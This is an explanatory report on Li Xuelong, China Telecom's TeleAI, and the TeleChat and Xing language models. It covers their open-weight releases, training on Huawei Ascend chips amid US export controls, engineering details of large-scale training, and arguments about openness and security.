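# Li Xuelong on open-weight models and Chinese-built computing at China Telecom

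## Who is Li Xuelong, and what are the TeleChat models?

Li Xuelong (李学龙; Xuelong Li in English publications) is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Institute of Artificial Intelligence of China Telecom, or TeleAI. China Telecom is one of China's large state-owned telecoms operators. Since January 2024 it has published a family of large language models called TeleChat, which it continued in 2026 under the name Xing 4. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The family matters outside the telecoms industry because anyone can download several of its models, and because China Telecom trains the recent ones on Chinese chips. Most developers of open models use graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's.

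Li came to language models from pattern recognition and computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images and video. The engineers' association IEEE made Li a fellow in its class of 2012 for work on pattern recognition in multimedia signal processing. Li joined China Telecom as the group's chief technology officer in 2023 and became director of TeleAI in 2024. A July 2025 TeleAI press release on the portal of the Dutch news agency ANP, *AI Flow by TeleAI Recognized as a Breakthrough Framework for AI Deployment*, lists both titles and a third, chief scientist of China Telecom.

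The evidence for late 2026 is thinner. On 20 July 2026 the website of the state broadcaster CCTV quoted Li as director of TeleAI (央视网, *中国原创技术“智传网”获全球AI大奖*, 2026). In mid-August a telecoms trade reporter, citing an internal China Telecom document, reported that the institute had gained two deputy directors, Chen Yin and Zhang Chi (吴, *独家：中国电信两个产业研究院新增副院长 都是技术骨干人才*, 2026). That article doesn't name a director or mention a departure. Li was therefore director in July and probably still is. The 2025 press release remains the better evidence that Li is chief technology officer, but it is more than a year old.

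The CCTV report was about a communications technology called AI Flow (智传网), and only indirectly about language models. An ordinary link sends all of a video's data. With AI Flow, a model at the sending end reduces the picture to a small set of tokens, the units such models process, and a model at the receiving end rebuilds the picture from them. According to 央视网, this cuts the data needed for a 1080p video from about 3.6 megabits a second to less than 100 kilobits, little enough for a drone over a disaster area to send live pictures through a narrow satellite link. Li said people could make calls with the bandwidth of a text message and watch videos with the bandwidth of a call. The 2025 press release describes AI Flow as work under Li's leadership, so for these two years Li's part in AI Flow is easier to document than any part in the language models.

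### Three bodies inside China Telecom

China Telecom's language models have come out under several names, and the differences matter for deciding what to credit to Li.

吴 lists TeleAI among the group's industry research institutes, alongside one for cloud computing. 东方财富网's *构建“端—边—云”一体化智能传输体系 智传网“网”住SAIL大奖* (2026) credits TeleAI with developing AI Flow, which in July 2026 won a SAIL award, the top prize of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. TeleAI also announced the September 2024 language models.

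China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd. has its own head. An undated MWC Shanghai speaker biography, *Zhongjiang He*, lists He Zhongjiang as chairman and general manager of the firm, which it calls "China Telecom AI company". In *China Telecom AI launches Xing4.0-29B-A4B open model*, the trade journalist Daws (2026) names "China Telecom AI", presumably the same firm, as the publisher of the September 2026 open model.

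The Xingchen AGI Lab produced *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026), the technical report on the Xing 4 series. The report's first page places the lab under China Telecom and mentions neither the institute nor the company. Xingchen (星辰, "stars") is China Telecom's Chinese brand for its models.

People work across these organizational boundaries. *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first models, lists 36 authors, all with their affiliation given only as China Telecom. He Zhongjiang, who heads the company, is listed first, and Li is seventh. Li's authorship is good evidence of some part in those models, though the paper gives the roles of equal lead contributor and corresponding author to other people. No similar evidence links Li to Xing 4. Directing TeleAI does not make Li an author of what another China Telecom body builds, so credit for that series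 belongs to the lab until evidence of Li's part appears.

### The releases

Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Several of the later models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. This design splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token (in text, a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. Xing4.0-29B-A4B, for example, has 29 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for each token, so it needs far less computation than if it used them all.

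- January 2024: TeleChat, in sizes of 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained the three on 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, mainly of Chinese and English text, and published chat versions of the two larger ones.
- September 2024: TeleChat2-115B, with more than 100 billion parameters, and a second model with 1 trillion parameters and no public name. Jiang, in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*, reported both for the *South China Morning Post* from a TeleAI statement, which called the smaller one open source.
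- 2025: TeleChat2.5 and T1. *TeleChat to Xing4* credits them, together with TeleChat2, with stronger reasoning, coding and handling of long texts.
- December 2025: TeleChat3, whose MoE versions range from hundreds of billions of parameters to more than a trillion.
- September 2026: Xing4.0-29B-A4B, an open model for agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. It accepts 256,000 tokens of input at once, and Daws describes it as light enough for a single desktop GPU.
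- Late 2026: Xing-4.1. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, spoke about it in Guangzhou on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). Ke said that authoritative evaluations placed it among the leading Chinese general-purpose models for agent and coding tasks, but the news reports name no evaluation.

The downloadable model is at the small end of the Xing 4 series. *TeleChat to Xing4* takes most of its engineering examples from a model with 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, and says that training at the trillion-parameter scale is still under way. Its abstract names only the 29-billion-parameter model as open. A long account of Ke's speech on the technology site IT168, *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程* (辛, 2026), does not mention any release of Xing-4.1's weights.

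The models also serve a large business. China Telecom's systems processed more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to Ke. Not all the models behind that traffic are its own. 辛 reports that the group's marketplace, TokenHub, offers customers more than 140 models. Its in-house agent, TeleAgent, had over 3 million users five months after launch. Ke said that data from this use feeds back into training and has made the group more determined to develop its own models.

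### What "open" means, and what the models run on

A model's weights are its trained parameters. When a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can keep the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data and continue using it even if the developer later withdraws it. They cannot tell from the weights alone how the developer made the model or what text it was trained on.

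In the full sense, open source means that the developer publishes the weights, the training code, documentation and enough information about the data, under a licence that permits free use and change. Everyday usage is looser. TeleAI's 2024 statement and the Xing 4 report both describe released models as "open source" or "open-sourced", but the term by itself means little more than that the weights can be downloaded. For the first TeleChat release, He and colleagues published the weights, code and about a terabyte of training text, a small part of a raw collection that they put at petabyte scale (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). How open each later release is depends on its licence and the files it includes.

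Training a large model takes thousands of processors working in sync for weeks or months. It also takes a software framework, which turns the description of a network into instructions for the processors and divides the work among them. The industry usually uses Nvidia's chips with PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta. Huawei offers its Ascend AI chips and its open-source framework, MindSpore, as replacements. The Ascend chips relevant to this report are the 910B and the newer 910C.

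*TeleChat to Xing4* reports that the lab pretrained the 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, and that it chose a network with fewer and wider layers partly because the chip is strongest at large matrix multiplications. TeleAI disclosed less in September 2024, when it said it had used tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. Jiang noted that it did not reveal which ones, and could only point to China Telecom's partnership with Huawei.

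### Why the choice of chip is political

Since 2022 the United States has limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has changed the limits several times. A Chinese developer that relies on Nvidia may therefore be allowed to buy a chip one year and barred from buying it the next. Chinese-designed chips avoid the limits on chip sales, but the controls on tools still affect the factories that make them. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei’s AI Challenge*, Dutch licensing rules still block the sale to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and cover some older deep ultraviolet machines. The United States and the Netherlands also restrict equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Chinese chipmakers can partly compensate by printing a layer in several passes on older machines, but this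 adds steps, time and chances of a defect. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, could tighten the equipment rules further; Dutch officials criticised it in November 2026. Every large model that a state-owned operator trains on Ascend chips can be used to argue that the controls have failed to stop China. TeleAI made that argument itself in 2024, when it said that China had "truly realised total self-sufficiency" in training language models at home.

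In Chinese policy, domestic compute (国产算力) means computing power from Chinese-designed chips and software, and independent and controllable (自主可控) describes technology that no foreign supplier or government can cut off or control. China Telecom's management also has a slogan, 国芯训国模, roughly "Chinese chips train Chinese models", which Ke repeated on 4 December. According to IT之家, Ke said in the same speech that the group runs six domestic computing clusters, each on the scale of ten thousand cards. The week before, China Telecom broadcast live for three days on how it trains a model on Chinese hardware. The broadcasts went out on the website of the state news agency Xinhua and other official channels, and 辛 gives a total of about 20 million views. Few companies advertise their choice of processor to an audience of that size, which suggests that the hardware is a large part of what China Telecom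 wants the public to notice about these models.

All these speakers also use the word anquan (安全), which can mean safety, in the sense that a system does no harm, or security, in the sense that a system is protected from attack or from being cut off. Ke used both senses within one passage of a speech on 18 July 2026, which 紫牛新闻's *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴* (2026) summarises at length. Most of the passage is about defence: AI that detects intrusions, an agent that checks program code for weaknesses before release, "AI against AI". Near the end, Ke turned to risks from AI itself and hoped that the technology would develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Translating anquan as "security" throughout would make Ke seem concerned only with defending systems, while using "safety" throughout would exaggerate his concern about the dangers of AI.

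The ambiguity carries over into English texts by Chinese authors. The first TeleChat paper, which lists Li as an author, has a paragraph headed "Security Filtering" about removing violent, inappropriate and politically sensitive material from the training data and disguising personal information. An American laboratory would probably put the violent material under safety and the personal information under privacy, and might have no heading for the politically sensitive material.

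## What has Li argued about openness, self-reliance and security?

No interview, speech or signed article has turned up in which Li personally argues for publishing weights, training on Chinese chips or governing AI in a particular way, though one may well exist in Chinese. Li's July 2026 remarks on CCTV's website were about AI Flow. The best available guide to Li's position is a set of technical reports that Li signed with dozens of colleagues, and those are mostly about engineering. TeleAI and China Telecom's chairman have spoken more freely on these subjects, but their statements are evidence of the institution's views, not Li's.

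Li did not have a prominent place in the author list of the first TeleChat paper. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Li last and as one of two corresponding authors, alongside He Zhongjiang. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists Li last, and as the only corresponding author. The last author of a scientific paper is usually the senior researcher, and a corresponding author answers for the paper. It is therefore fair to hold Li responsible for the reasons given in the two 2025 reports, though the author lists do not show who drafted which sentence.

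### The case for openness

Li and his colleagues began the first TeleChat paper by objecting that the developers of prominent models such as GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed few details, so outsiders without the parameters could neither examine the systems thoroughly nor adapt them. They also criticised the developers of several open Chinese models for explaining pretraining in detail but writing little about how they turned the result into a chat model, including what went into the fine-tuning data and how they joined up the turns of a conversation. They said their own release was meant to encourage others to reproduce fine-tuned models and to "foster responsible development".

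Eighteen months later, the emphasis had shifted from inspecting models to using them. Wang and colleagues credited open-weight models in general with making the technology accessible to developers, widening participation in research, promoting innovation through collaboration and speeding up applications. They published versions of TeleChat with 35 and 115 billion parameters, along with code for fine-tuning, deployment and quantization (storing the parameters less precisely so that a model fits on smaller machines). They gave no figures for these benefits and did not say whether TeleChat had produced any of them.

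The stated aim of TeleChat3 was to speed up progress in language models by sharing reliable and efficient ways of training them. Liu and colleagues recommend the release for its infrastructure. This change of emphasis may have more to do with the papers' subjects than with any change of mind, since the TeleChat3 report is about training infrastructure.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

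1. People who lack a model's weights cannot examine it thoroughly or adapt it.
2. With the weights, more people can do research and build applications.
3. More research and more applications are good for the field.
4. TeleAI should therefore publish weights.

The signed reports state the first two steps explicitly, assume the third, and put the fourth into practice. None of their introductions discusses whether a published model might be used harmfully, which is the usual objection to the third step.

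A company could also release a model openly out of self-interest, because developers who build on it may stay for later versions and get used to the chips and software underneath. Openness would then support self-reliance, since a Chinese chip with many developers is a more serious rival to Nvidia's than a chip with few. Li and the co-authors don't include this argument in their stated reasons for release, so it has to be inferred. The best support for it is in the technical part of the TeleChat3 report.

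Training a network with the same data and settings on two makes of chip can produce different results, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and the frameworks may implement the same operation slightly differently. Liu and colleagues describe how to find the cause. An engineer starts with a tiny model on a single device and checks that the results match on both platforms, then adds devices and parameters until they diverge, and compares the intermediate values at that point. In one project on thousands of devices, the team traced a divergence to an inconsistency in how a framework applied weight decay, a routine correction that keeps parameters from growing too large. The method would be useful to any team that wanted to move its training to Ascend. Seventeen of the report's 54 authors work at Huawei, which makes Ascend chips and would benefit if more teams switched to them.

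The one link between Li's own research programme and the language models is AI Flow, a system in which models on users' devices, nearby network equipment and the cloud divide up work. Wang and colleagues note that their models can work this way because they share one architecture and the same kind of training data but come in different sizes, and they cite a paper on AI Flow by Shao Jiawei and Li. Such a system needs models that can run outside the operator's data centres, and downloadable weights would help to spread them. But Wang and colleagues use AI Flow to explain the range of sizes, not the decision to publish the weights.

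### The case for domestic compute

TeleAI's boldest claim is still the "total self-sufficiency" of its September 2024 statement. As the institute's director, Li would normally have known of such an announcement, but there is no evidence that Li wrote it or has repeated its wording. Much of the political context came from the press. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* presented the news as a sign of China's progress under US sanctions, and mentioned reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was planning a model trained mainly on Huawei chips.

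The following year Li signed a much drier report, in which Wang and colleagues disclose that China Telecom trained the first TeleChat models on 640 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and the next series on a cluster of 8,000 Ascend chips at the group's computing centre in Shanghai. They explain that the team needed more computing power as the models grew, and this centre could provide it. US export controls may have been a second reason, or even the main one, but Wang and colleagues don't mention them in explaining the move.

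Of the work published under Li's name, the end of the TeleChat3 report comes closest to an argument for self-reliance. Liu and colleagues describe their work there as a mature "full-stack solution tailored to domestic computational ecosystems". In the abstract and introduction, they omit "domestic" and refer only to "hardware ecosystems". The closing description shows that they regard a training system built around Chinese hardware as an achievement. They do not explain there why such a system is desirable, and their wording falls well short of a claim that China no longer needs foreign technology.

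Ke Ruiwen, the chairman, is more direct. In his speech of 4 December, as IT之家 reported, he said that China Telecom had "always" (始终) kept to its slogan, 国芯训国模, and gave Xing-4.1, which the group trained on Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, as the latest example. "Always" is too strong, because the group trained the first TeleChat on 640 A100s and has followed the slogan only since TeleChat2.

Ke's reasons are partly technological and partly financial. In the speech of 18 July 2026, as summarised by 紫牛新闻, the slogan appears in a passage on mastering key core technologies, which also covers AI Flow and adapting Xirang (息壤), the group's platform for managing computing power, to Chinese chips. In December, according to 辛, Ke said that a new generation of Chinese computing hardware was maturing quickly and, together with better software techniques, was lowering the cost of each token. A buyer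 who doesn't care where the chips come from could still accept the argument about cost.

The full argument for domestic compute has two premises, that a foreign supplier may stop selling and that Chinese chips are good enough to train large models. If both are true, a company that depends on such models has reason to train them on Chinese chips. The reports Li signed offer evidence for the second premise. The risk of being cut off is a familiar theme of Chinese technology policy, and Li very probably knows the argument. But the reports do not give that risk as a reason for using Ascend, and neither does any statement by Li in person. Ke, rather than Li, stated the conclusion as a rule for the whole group.

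### Security and governance

The third argument is that control of the whole stack, from chips through framework to model, serves security (anquan). An operator that controls every layer can look for and repair faults in each, and keep the system running when a supplier withdraws. This is a plausible reading of China Telecom's strategy, but Li does not give it as a reason in the signed reports, and even Ke does not quite make the argument.

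In the July speech, Ke discussed Chinese chips in the first of several numbered points and security in the third. Ke used "full-stack" security to mean defending every layer against attack, from computing power and networks to data, models and applications. Ke said that wherever the group's AI services reached, protection would extend at the same time, and promised products that are "secure and controllable" (安全可控). That phrase replaces "independent" in the policy term 自主可控 with "secure". A foreign-made system could in principle meet Ke's standard if its operator defended it well. Any inference from "Chinese-made" to "secure" is therefore the listener's own, though Ke's audience would probably make it easily.

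The TeleChat3 report documents a gain in training speed from access to the chips' firmware, the software built into them. Ascend chips drop into a power-saving mode when their operations are very short, and training a mixture-of-experts model involves many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Liu and colleagues changed a threshold in the firmware and raised throughput by 25 to 30% on tasks using 4,096 devices. A customer would find that hard to do without the chipmaker's cooperation. The same access could in principle help to find or close a security hole, but Liu and colleagues present the change only as a way to train faster.

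Li's views on AI governance are even less well documented. No definition by Li of "intelligent governance" (智能治理) has turned up, and the Chinese phrase can mean either governing AI or using AI to govern something else. In the July speech, Ke drew a corresponding distinction about security (安全, anquan) with the slogans "AI for 安全" (using AI for security) and "安全 for AI" (securing AI itself). Nothing so far shows which of the two Li would stress.

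China Telecom itself has said more. Ke told the July audience that the group helps draw up frameworks and rules for AI governance, and works with others in the industry to assess and respond to the risks of AI applications. In September 2025, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), China Telecom issued a white paper with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Huawei, Ant Group, Tsinghua University and other partners. It covers the security risks that AI agents face and proposes ways to manage them. The police institute's involvement and the paper's release during a national cybersecurity awareness week suggest that it started from a concern with protecting networks. Li's only known connection with the paper is working for China Telecom.

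Of all the texts Li has signed, the 2024 phrase about "responsible development" comes closest to linking governance with the publication of weights. He and his colleagues do not define it, but from the complaint that precedes it, they seem to mean that outsiders can check and reproduce a model if its makers explain how they built it. This argument from transparency supports publishing data and methods at least as strongly as it supports publishing weights.

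The signed reports also describe precautions with training data. For the first TeleChat, He and colleagues set their security filter to catch as much as possible, even though this discarded many harmless passages, and noted that the rejected material could serve as negative examples in later training. For the next series, Wang and colleagues used language models to flag toxic, biased or inappropriate text. Neither measure lets the developer control what people do with the weights after downloading them.

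## How open are the models, and how far are they built on Chinese technology?

China Telecom has published weights for every generation of the TeleChat line, and the newest model is the largest so far. It released this model, the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview, in November 2026, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The Xingchen AGI Lab's *TeleChat to Xing4* describes how the model was trained, but its abstract does not mention the release, so readers who rely on the abstract may wrongly conclude that the model is closed. The weights were already on the main download platforms when China Telecom formally launched the model on 4 December, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026).

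According to a Huawei post relayed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), the lab is part of China Telecom's AI company, apparently the firm that He Zhongjiang heads. This is another reason not to credit Xing 4 to Li's institute.

### What each release contains

A developer first pretrains a base model on raw text, then trains it further to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Researchers value the base model's weights because they show what pretraining alone produced, and because other teams can add their own post-training without first undoing the developer's.

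| Generation | Weights published | Other material | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat (2024) | 7B and 12B, chat versions only | Code; about a terabyte of training text | Not established |
| TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 (2024–25) | 35B and 115B of each, post-trained only | Code for fine-tuning, quantization and deployment | None attached to TeleChat2.5 |
| TeleChat3 (from December 2025) | 105B-A4.7B-Thinking, 36B-Thinking, Coder-36B-Thinking | Inference code, usage examples, report on training infrastructure | Not established |
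| Xing4.0-29B-A4B (September 2026) | 29B | Covered in the Xing 4 technical report | Not established |
| Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | 285B | 32-page technical report | Not established |

No downloadable trillion-parameter model from either family has been found. Liu and colleagues give the dimensions of three TeleChat3 models, with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters, and say they are releasing "the TeleChat3 models" openly. Outside sources list smaller models. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* names the 105-billion-parameter model as the flagship, alongside a 36-billion-parameter one, and the Hugging Face page for the report by Wang and colleagues links to a coding version of the 36-billion-parameter model.

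The fullest outside check, the European Open Source AI Index's *TeleChat* (2026), covers only TeleChat2.5. It reports downloadable chat weights, a preprint and a description of the hardware, but no base weights, training data, datasheet or licence attached to the model. Its verdict on data is slightly harsh, since Wang and colleagues describe the kinds of text they used, from web pages and encyclopedias to material from more than twenty industries, and how they removed duplicates. But they don't identify the collections, so nobody could rebuild the training set from their account.

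The index's verdict on code is less reliable. Wang and colleagues say they published a full codebase, while the index's editors saw only sparse code and a few examples. But the index's training-code link leads to the repository of Qwen3, another Chinese company's model, so the editors may have judged the wrong files.

A mirror of the model card for TeleAI's *TeleChat2.5* carries a warning that its metadata, where a Hugging Face publisher normally declares a licence, is empty or missing. Without clear licence terms, a company can download a model and still not know whether it may sell a product built on it.

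Over time, China Telecom has disclosed more about its hardware and less about its training data. It released a sample of the training text with the first TeleChat. The TeleChat3 and Xing 4 reports explain in great detail how to run thousands of Ascend chips, but neither has a section on the pretraining text. None of these releases clearly meets the full definition of open source. They are open-weight models, and the later ones come with unusually good engineering notes.

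The weights are still useful, and a model trained on Huawei's chips can run on other hardware. mlx-community's *TeleChat3-36B-Thinking-bf16* is a volunteer conversion of one such model for MLX, Apple's framework for running models on its own computers. FlagRelease adapted the same model to the S5000, a chip from the Chinese firm Moore Threads, and compared it with a copy on an Nvidia H100. The Moore Threads version scored 76.6 against the Nvidia copy's 73.3 on the mathematics test AIME 2024, and 68.69 against 70.56 on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

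### Moving a training run from Nvidia to Ascend

Moving training to new chips is harder than moving a finished model. Engineers first have to show that the chips get the arithmetic right, since small rounding differences can build up over a very large number of additions. Liu and colleagues start with single operations, such as a sum or a matrix multiplication. They run each one on an ordinary processor, usually at higher precision, and compare the Ascend chip's result with that one. The error they tolerate grows with the number of additions. For 32-bit numbers, it is 0.0001 below 2,000 additions and 0.008 at 200,000.

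Extreme inputs can distort the test's results. One operation multiplies a set of numbers together, and calculating its gradient (how the error changes with each input) requires division. When one input was almost zero, the division magnified a previously harmless rounding error. The team now sets a lower limit on inputs when testing operations.

Next, the engineers compare whole models on the two platforms, because the point at which the results diverge helps locate the fault. If the very first loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, differs between the platforms, the fault is probably in the calculation that produces the prediction. When the team traced its weight-decay fault, the first losses matched and the trouble appeared in the backward pass, which suggested a problem with the gradients or with the routine that updates the parameters.

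The work then has to be spread over thousands of chips, because no single chip can hold a model of this size. One common method, pipeline parallelism, gives each group of chips a block of layers and passes small batches of data along the line. The last group is idle while the line fills, and the first is idle while it drains. With *p* groups and *m* batches, each group is idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. For four groups and eight batches, this is 3/11, or about 27%.

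For TeleChat3, Liu and colleagues gave each group of chips several separate blocks of layers and let the chips communicate while they computed, which raised training speed by about 10%. They also wrote a program to choose how to divide the work, which saved engineers' time by cutting the planning from about seven days to half a day. Its plan for the 438-billion-parameter model was barely faster than the best human one, at 39.97 seconds per training step against 40.08.

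The Xing 4 team removed the pipeline. Huawei groups Ascend chips into units called SuperPoDs, with very fast links within each unit and slower ones between them. The team spreads each layer's parameters over chips within a SuperPoD, gathers them just before the layer runs and frees the memory afterwards. SuperPoDs exchange data only to combine gradients. On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, this cut a training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8, raising throughput by about 14%, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 16.1%.

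Two further changes cut the step to 24.5 seconds. One stopped several chips from repeating the same calculation when they updated the parameters, and the other finished part of the attention mechanism's gradient work earlier. All these times come from the test cluster, not the production run on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards.

### One late process

The ordinary processors (CPUs) in each server can also slow a large cluster, because they feed data and instructions to the Ascend chips. The processes in a group exchange results several times during each training step, and none can continue until the slowest has sent its results. A monitoring program that briefly occupies one CPU can therefore delay many chips.

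The Xingchen lab restricted each training process to its own set of CPU cores (pinning) and moved system services and other background work to different cores (isolation). Together, these changes raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192.

The more processes there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be late at any given step. As a hypothetical example, if each process had a one in 10,000 chance of being late at a step, independently of the others, about 5% of steps would have at least one late process with 512 processes, and about 56% would with 8,192.

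The lab planned to test three pinning schemes, each with isolation on and off, but it reports only the combined gain from pinning and isolation, so outsiders can't tell which helped more. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported a 10–15% gain from similar measures on clusters of up to 4,096 devices. Their gain was larger even though their cluster was smaller, so the initial amount of interference probably matters as well as the number of chips.

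While pretraining TeleChat2, Wang and colleagues counted 36 failures of optical modules, which carry data between machines, and 33 of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. Together these made up 37% of all failures. The core hardware ran for four days on average between failures, and the longest uninterrupted training session lasted 288 hours. The team complained that it lacked good tools for finding faulty machines.

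Wang and colleagues used between 33.8% and 36.3% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity in the configurations they list for the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2 model. RCR Wireless noted in January 2026 that China Telecom had not shared training efficiency or failure rates for TeleChat3, or a comparison with Nvidia hardware. The TeleChat2 figures provide some of this information for a different model, but they do not show what the same run would have cost on Nvidia's chips.

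### Fitting the model to the chip

Another reason the lab prefers fewer, wider layers is that the 910C is weak in memory bandwidth and in its vector units, which process numbers element by element. Each additional layer adds work that the chip does poorly, such as rescaling values, choosing experts and moving data.

The lab therefore compared two networks, one with 60 layers and experts 1,536 units wide, the other with 45 layers and experts 2,048 units wide. Multiplying layers by width gives 92,160 for both, so their total expert capacity is about the same. The wider network trained about 10% faster, even though it sends each token through eight experts per layer instead of six. The lab says the change preserved quality, but its published comparison covers only speed.

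The paper's abstract lists, under "measurements", a gain of up to 4.68 times in prefill throughput, the speed at which a model processes its input before answering. But the figure comes from a simulation of 32 cards and inputs of 256,000 tokens, run on Huawei's simulator, Zhanlu. It compares a plain version of the attention mechanism with one that uses only a selection of earlier tokens and reuses that selection across layers. The lab warns that such results may be more optimistic than those from a real deployment.

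To speed up text generation, a small helper model drafts several tokens at once and the main model checks them. The lab reports that this raised output on the mathematics test GSM8K from 35.4 to 115.8 tokens a second, and that the speedup across six tests ranged from 2.67 to 3.77 times.

### How domestic is "domestic"?

China Telecom says that the chips, framework and training process for its new model, Xing4.1-Preview, are all domestic, and that it developed the data, model and inference itself (杨, 2026, *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化*). This claim covers several things that have different origins.

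The software is mostly Chinese. The MindSpore framework comes from Huawei, and the selective attention design comes from DeepSeek and Z.ai, also Chinese companies, rather than from China Telecom itself. In post-training, the lab generates the model's practice answers with SGLang, an open-source engine that grew out of American university research and builds on PyTorch, so "domestic framework" describes the pretraining better than the whole process. A foreign government would find it hard to cut off access to SGLang because its code is public, so relying on it is less risky than relying on an imported chip.

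The chips are designed in China too, but their processor dies and memory may come from elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to identify their makers, had found processor dies from TSMC of Taiwan and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea in samples of the 910C. China Telecom's 8,192 cards may not contain the same parts, because Huawei also uses the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its suppliers may have changed since.

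China Telecom could clear this up by naming the makers of the dies and memory in its clusters, but the two technical reports on its Ascend training infrastructure do not name them. RCR Wireless described TeleChat3's chips as "domestically designed". The evidence supports that description, but not a claim that every important part came from China. Even a die made in a Chinese factory may depend on the imported equipment that the export controls target.

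RCR Wireless wrongly called TeleChat3 China's first large MoE series trained entirely on such chips. Huawei had published a report on its own Pangu Ultra MoE in May 2025, about seven months before the TeleChat3 report. Huawei trained that 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

The MindSpore blog makes the narrower claim that the 105-billion-parameter model was China's first open-source, fully self-developed, fine-grained MoE model of its class. Huawei's report alone does not refute this, because a company can publish a report without releasing the model's weights, and "fully self-developed" is open to interpretation.

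Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, makes a similar claim about Xing4.1-Preview, calling it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology, but does not list competing models. The claim would be false if the weights of Pangu Ultra MoE, or of any other larger model trained on Chinese chips, were openly available.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

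In the November 2026 rankings from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking organisation, Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 on agent tasks and tied for third place with Hy3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash shared first place with 96.6, according to 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026). Xing4.1-Preview also came third in coding with 73.3, ten points ahead of an older DeepSeek Flash model.

These are good results for a model trained on Ascend chips. However, "Flash" usually marks a developer's lighter, faster version, so Xing4.1-Preview has matched some of its rivals' smaller models, not necessarily their best. The agent test also barely separates the leading models, whose scores are within 0.4 points of each other near the top of the scale. The coding result is more informative because the scores are lower and there is a wide gap between third and fourth place.

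*TeleChat to Xing4* doesn't help much here because it uses familiar mathematics and coding tests to measure how fast the model produces text, not how often its answers are right.

None of the rivals named in these accounts is a US model, and 辛 reported that Ke Ruiwen compared the model only with Chinese ones. In January 2026, KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* described TeleChat3 as still behind the leading US models on key benchmarks. Xing4.1-Preview is probably closer to the US models of that time, but US developers have since improved theirs too. Since it ties with the lighter versions of its Chinese competitors, it is unlikely to match the best US models.

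## Does publishing such models make AI safer or more dangerous?

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both security and safety, and training on Ascend chips helps China Telecom with only the first. It protects the group if a supplier stops selling chips or a government forbids the sale, but it doesn't affect whether a published model would help a stranger write malicious software. The chip makes little difference to what a model can do. When FlagRelease ran the same TeleChat3 model on a Chinese chip and an Nvidia chip, the scores were close. Checking whether a model is harmless therefore requires testing the model itself.

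The word "controllable" in the policy term 自主可控 also fits a model less well once its weights are published. A company with its own chips and framework controls how it makes a model, but after publishing the weights, it no longer controls who runs the model or for what purpose.

### What people gain from the weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of benefit from publishing model weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider use and a broader spread of power. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI publishes weights and so has a stake in the question, though most of the framework is about risks.

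Li and his colleagues argued in 2024 that publishing models allows more scrutiny. Researchers who hold the weights can examine a model's internal workings and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use, neither of which a hosted service normally allows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) agrees that having more testers makes it more likely that someone finds a harmful flaw, but says this isn't guaranteed. Someone still has to do the testing, and the fullest outside check of a TeleChat model, by the European Open Source AI Index, covered which files China Telecom had published, not how the model behaves.

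The argument about access rests on cost. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model, far more than most universities or small countries can afford. If the weights are published, a team can adapt the finished model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the example of Malaysia, where a local company runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips and a national laboratory has adapted Z.AI's.

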